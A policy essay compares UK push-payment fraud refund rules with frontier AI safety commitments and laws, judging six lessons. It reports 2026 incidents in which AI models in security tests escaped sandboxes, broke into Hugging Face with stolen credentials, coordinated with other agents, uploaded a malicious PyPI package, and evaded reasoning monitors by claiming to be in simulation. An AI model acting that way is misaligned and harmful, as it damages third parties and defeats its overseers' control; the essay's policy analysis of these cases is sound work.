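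Fraud losses can also be refunded. A bank that wrongly refuses the homeowner can repair most of the damage by paying £10,000 with interest. Some possible harms from frontier AI can't be reversed, because nobody can undo a death or retrieve every copy of a stolen model.

The institutions differ too. British banks already had a statutory regulator and an ombudsman whose rulings bound them, and they could not escape British rules without giving up British customers. AI developers have no ombudsman, and they compete with rivals abroad that a national law may not reach. The EU's AI Act narrows this last difference because it applies to any company that offers its models in the EU.

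These differences do most damage to lessons about money and measurement. They do less to lessons about how companies interpret their own promises.

### The firms that stayed out

The Code did not cover the smaller firms where fraudsters were most likely to bank. That finding is solid, but large banking groups still received most of the stolen money, and most unrefunded losses fell on signatories' customers.

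The Seoul commitments have a similar gap, since DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign them. But signing is a poor guide to which AI companies are dangerous. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, xAI and Mistral, which both signed, got the same failing grade as DeepSeek. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among those that broke into outside systems that summer, though all three companies had signed the commitments and published safety frameworks.

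The payments lesson applies to the misuse of AI but not to loss of control. A fraudster can choose where to open an account and will look for the weakest checks. Criminals who want an AI model's help can likewise choose the developer with the weakest safeguards, so a few careless developers could undo the safeguards of all the others. Loss of control is different because the most capable models are the best at escaping their developers' control, and the companies that make them did sign the voluntary commitments.

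Lawmakers must also decide which companies to cover. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the tougher Californian bill of 2024, he argued that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 still uses computing power to decide which developers it covers. Experts surveyed for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided on such thresholds, which are easy to measure but also easy to game. They widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a system's risks are acceptable.

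### What three texts leave the firm to decide

The Seoul companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that its safeguards will bring the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards can do that, it must not develop or deploy the model. Under the text the UK government announced, companies should also explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

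The table compares this promise with clause R2 of the Code and the standard of caution in the compulsory rules. The threshold in the refund texts is carelessness by the customer, which frees the bank from paying.

| Question | Seoul commitments | The Code, clause R2 | Compulsory standard of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line? | Each company | The Code's drafters, in general terms such as "reasonable basis for believing" | The regulator, in four requirements |
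| Who judges whether a case crosses it? | The company | The bank | The bank |
| What must the firm prove? | Nothing to anyone outside | That one of five grounds applies | That the customer breached a requirement through gross negligence |
| What may it do then? | Choose its safeguards, and carry on if it thinks they are enough | Refuse the refund or pay anyway | Refuse the refund or pay anyway |
| Who can overrule it? | Nobody | The ombudsman | The ombudsman |
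| Who can change the line? | The company, if it publishes its reasons | The Lending Standards Board | The regulator |

The most important difference is what happens when the firm does nothing. A bank that never investigated the homeowner's claim owed a refund, because R1 required one unless the bank could justify an exception. An AI company can carry on if it never concludes that its model has reached a threshold. A commitment modelled on the refund rules would forbid release until the company had shown that the risk was below the threshold.

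Suppose two AI companies both promise to hold back any model that gives "significant" help to someone making a biological weapon. Each asks untrained volunteers to attempt 100 harmless steps that resemble the real work. In both tests, the volunteers complete 25 steps with only the internet and 40 with the model. One company decides that 15 extra steps are significant and holds its model back. The other decides that they are not and releases its equally dangerous model. Both have kept their promise, just as two banks could read R2 in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same builder.

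A regulator could remove this disagreement by fixing the limit at 10 extra steps. The second company might then give the internet-only volunteers another week, in which they complete 32 steps. The model's advantage would fall to eight, and the release would go ahead. The company would no longer choose the threshold, but it would still choose how to design the test. The compulsory refund rules had a similar effect. Banks now rarely refuse a claim because the customer was careless, but they still decide whether a case is fraud at all and whether the customer was vulnerable, and their decisions on vulnerability are very uneven.

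The Payment Systems Regulator did close one loophole by describing it in its guidance. Which? had complained that banks were refusing refunds because customers had clicked past on-screen warnings, according to Finextra's *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*. The guidance to the compulsory rules bars firms from relying on "boilerplate" warnings. A warning counts only if it is specific to the customer, the scam and the payment, and a customer who goes ahead anyway is not automatically grossly negligent. The regulator also forbids firms to add their own requirements to the four it sets for customers. But firms must still judge how certain the warning was and how complex the scam was, and two fraud teams could reach different conclusions.

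Company frameworks leave much more open. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared thresholds and found that OpenAI had not explained how it had defined its own. Google DeepMind described its misuse thresholds in words, based on how far a model would "uplift" someone trying to cause severe harm.

It may be too early to expect anything more exact. Banks have assessed fraud claims for decades, whereas the threshold survey found that experts disagreed even about what an AI company should do once its model crosses a threshold. That is a fair reason not to put a single number into law yet, but it does not justify letting the company alone decide whether it has kept its promise. The Code's vague test gradually became clearer because ombudsmen ruled on individual cases, and no one does that for AI. The lesson about vague exceptions therefore applies even more strongly to AI companies than it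 did to banks.

### Inspections without penalties

The Lending Standards Board criticised banks in 2020, 2021 and 2022 for judging customers against a standard that the Code did not contain, but it could not fine them. This suggests that an inspector needs penalties, although the banks did improve in other ways. Intelligent Fin.tech, a trade magazine, credits the Board's June 2021 warning with significant increases in refund rates and a fall in the amount stolen. The dates fit, since the share of losses returned across the market rose sharply in 2022. But a minister promised legislation in November 2021, and banks may have been responding to that. The evidence that weak oversight leaves faults in place is therefore good only for refund decisions.

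Outside investigators of AI companies have had less freedom than the Board. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company let in researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and fixed the problem, the subjects on which an inspector would be most useful.

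Anthropic later gave METR wider terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents. The investigators can see records from outside the period in question, and staff may share confidential information with them. But Anthropic chose the investigator, and the work lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. In the payments case, the Board depended on firms that could leave, but it decided what to inspect once a bank had signed.

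Investigators of AI companies have one advantage over the Board, which never named a bank: the public knows which company the METR and Redwood report concerns. A damaging report might have some of the effect of a fine, because the few leading developers compete for the same staff and customers. This is the best argument against applying the payments lesson to AI, but it holds only if the company agrees to let investigators examine what went wrong.

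California has the opposite problem to the Board's. Its Attorney General can seek penalties from large developers, but no official inspects them. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 (Mission Local). Depending on the type of risk, between 62% and 87% of experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) agreed that outside audits before release would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. Their answers are informed guesses, because hardly anyone had yet tried such audits under a law. Still, the payments record and this survey both suggest that AI companies need an outside check that they cannot limit or end.

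### What a countable AI harm would look like

The 2026 security tests came closer than anything before them to producing an AI equivalent of a fraud statistic. In each test, a developer gave its models a hacking exercise, usually switching off their normal safeguards to measure what they could do.

The OpenAI models were confined to an isolated network, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting that network to the outside. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions (KQED). According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

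Anthropic then checked its own records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three cases in which a misconfiguration gave a model internet access although it had been told it had none. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the main public store for Python code. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

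The company later found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records from tests and training and found nothing else as serious. Its published figures allow several different counts:

| What to count | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 |
| Test runs in which a model entered an outside system | 7 |
| Systems that installed the malicious package | 15 |
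| Runs with a break-in, per million checked in July | 43 |
| Runs with a break-in, per million checked in the wider search | 0.015 |

The last two rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. The July search covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have reached the internet, while the wider search included huge numbers of records in which it had little chance or reason to. The smaller denominator is better for judging the danger, just as a refund rate should leave out payments that were never eligible. A company could still truthfully publish the rate based on the larger denominator.

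Finding the cases is harder than choosing a denominator. A homeowner defrauded by a builder knows within a week that the builder has gone, but the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed that a model had been in their systems. Without the company's search, nobody would have counted these cases. Automatic monitoring may not find such cases either. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

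The companies also decide how to classify what they find. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after more tests, it had concluded that the models were misaligned. It found that they had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its models look worse. But the company with the most to lose made the first classification, as a bank does when it decides whether a customer's claim is really fraud.

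Not every case involved a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it access. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

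None of these counted under California's law. A state emergency official told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself then asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

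That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and at least the first two of Anthropic's cases. Because of the word "could", it might also cover failed attempts, which are useful warnings. It would leave out a model that escapes its test environment without entering anyone else's system, as another unreleased OpenAI model did that July when it posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. A workable statistic might count each outside organisation whose systems a model entered without permission, whether or not the organisation lost money, and record escapes separately. Both counts would need a fixed denominator and someone outside the company to check its search for incidents.

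Such a count would measure warning signs. A stolen pound is itself the harm that refund rules exist to reduce, whereas a break-in during a test is evidence about a different and much larger harm that might follow. A company could cut its break-ins to zero by isolating its tests properly and still have a reckless model.

### Liability, publicity and insurance

Making firms pay refunds seems to have changed their conduct more than naming them publicly did. The consultancy Frontier Economics found that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose from refunds, and that the regulator's league tables had little direct effect. The comparison had no control group, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

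If the same is true of AI, American states have chosen the weaker tool. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Winshell counted liability provisions among the things the sponsors of California's law traded away. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive.

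Publication may still have more effect in AI than it did in payments. The league tables were meant for customers, who mostly ignored them. Safety frameworks are read by prosecutors, researchers and the company's own employees, who can hold the company to what it has promised. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public assurances about its testing. A legal duty to publish is more effective when somebody can sue a company for not doing what its document says.

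Liability also suited fraud unusually well. Refunds were small and frequent, and each one reached the firm within weeks as a bill it could have avoided. Liability deters very large harms less well because a company cannot pay more than it has, as the legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but bankruptcy limits the company's own expected loss to $100 million. Liability would give it no reason to spend more than that to remove the risk, even if removing it cost $200 million, far less than the expected harm.

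The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would add punitive damages when a company causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If a break-in cost its victim $5 million, and such a failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to $1 trillion of damage, the company would owe another $100 million. It would then pay for the risk while it could still afford to. The chance of catastrophe is hard to estimate, though. A court that put it at 1 in a million would add only $1 million, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which figure is right.

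Weil also suggested compulsory insurance. Because insurers pay for accidents, they have reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. The compulsory refund rules worked in roughly the same way, by charging firms for the fraudsters among their customers. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI. They may also refuse to cover the largest losses. American law has dealt with this in nuclear power since 1957 by requiring operators to carry insurance and capping what the industry must pay. The UK regulator made a similar compromise when it cut the maximum refund claim to £85,000, partly to protect small firms. Any cap leaves victims to bear the losses above it, which in AI could be nearly all of the losses.

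Liability for AI incidents would also depend more on companies' honesty than liability for bank fraud did, because fraud victims report their own losses. OpenAI itself revealed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, and that disclosure led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. If every admission led to a large bill, companies would have less reason to search their records. A law could reduce this effect by penalising concealed incidents much more heavily than promptly reported ones, but it would still need a way to uncover the concealed ones.

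Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Tackling APP fraud in the UK* (2024) reports that critics also called compulsory refunds a compensation scheme that acts only after the fraud has happened. The fall in fraud at the worst firms answers that criticism well for payments, but not for AI harms that nobody could compensate. Liability is therefore worth copying for moderate, traceable harms such as break-ins, but it cannot replace rules about prevention for the largest harms.

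### What the voluntary years were worth

The voluntary Code was useful to the people who wrote and evaluated the compulsory rules that replaced it. The regulator kept the Code's exception for vulnerable customers and dropped the test that banks had misused for years. Frontier Economics could also compare the new rules with refund figures from the Code's years.

It is less certain whether the Code delayed the law. If the regulator was right about the obstacle in EU law, the Code delayed nothing in its first 19 months, and ministers' choice of a large, slow bill caused much of the later wait. Without a voluntary scheme to point to, the regulator might have pressed ministers harder, but nothing in the record proves it.

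The AI companies' voluntary frameworks have already served as a template for regulation, since SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require similar ones. But three years of commitments have produced many documents and no regularly published data on incidents, so anyone evaluating these laws will have little earlier data to compare against.

The case that AI regulation came too late rests mainly on SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and a former OpenAI employee thought it would have brought state policy forward by about two years. Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress. It is also unclear whether auditors would have spotted the danger in advance, because Anthropic's own tests before release did not reveal behaviour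 as serious as its models later showed.

The counterargument is that an early law can lock in a bad standard. Anthropic's trouble applying its own thresholds supports this. A law that copied them in 2023 would have required every developer to use tests that soon stopped being informative. Voluntary policies can change much faster, and Anthropic issued four versions of its own between February and May 2026. But the first of those versions removed its promise to pause, so companies can also use this flexibility to drop commitments that are expensive to keep.

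SB 53's definition of a serious incident, written in 2025, did not cover the first big incident, which came less than a year later. Opponents of early rules can call that a premature standard. Supporters can reply that because the failure was public, lawmakers and even OpenAI were soon discussing a stronger version. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the Act "was designed to be updated". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, still did not regret doing so, and Khanna wanted federal regulation instead.

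British lawmakers avoided part of this dilemma. Section 72 obliged the regulator to require refunds but left it to write the terms, so it could change the maximum claim in weeks without going back to Parliament. That also let firms lobby at the last minute for a lower maximum. New York has given its financial regulator similar freedom to make rules about AI. For AI, a legal duty with details that a regulator can revise looks better than either waiting for settled science or writing today's tests into a statute.

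### Harm outside the rules

The refund rules do not cover push payment fraud abroad. Losses to it from personal accounts nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, though Frontier Economics could not tell how much of the increase the rules had caused. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *APP fraud and other scams involving authorised payments or withdrawals* also lists card payments and cash withdrawals among the exclusions, so fraudsters have several ways to avoid the rules.

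AI laws have similar limits. A developer can train a model just below a computing threshold, or avoid the duties that come with release by keeping a powerful model for its own use. The incidents of 2026 happened during testing, where SB 53 barely applied. Developers would have run the same tests without the law, so the incidents are evidence of a gap in the rules, not evidence that the law shifted harm into testing.

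AI developers also have less reason to move than fraudsters. A fraudster loses almost nothing by asking a victim to send money abroad. A developer that left the EU to avoid its rules would lose customers, and one that trained a smaller model to avoid California's rules would fall behind its rivals. People who misuse models are more like fraudsters, because they can switch to a less guarded model in minutes. Displacement is therefore a reasonable worry about rules on misuse, but only a possibility for now with rules on developers.

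### Verdicts on the six lessons

| Candidate lesson | Evidence from payments | Does it apply to frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary schemes miss the riskiest firms | Strong for firms that held fraudsters' accounts, weaker for refunds | Yes for misuse; no for loss of control, where leading signatories had the known incidents |
| Firms read vague exceptions unevenly, and compulsion does not end this | Strong | Yes, and more so, because AI companies set their own thresholds and have no ombudsman |
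| An overseer without sanctions finds faults that persist | Good for refund decisions, mixed otherwise | Probably; AI investigators have had even less freedom, though they can name the company |
| Liability moves firms more than published figures do | Fairly good, but without a control group | Partly: for moderate, traceable harms, not for catastrophes or harms that only the company can detect |
| Voluntary years supply a template and data but may delay the law | Strong for the template and data, uncertain for the delay | Template yes, data hardly at all; the delay is plausible but unproven |
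| Rules push harm outside their scope | Suggestive | Likely for misuse, untested for developers |
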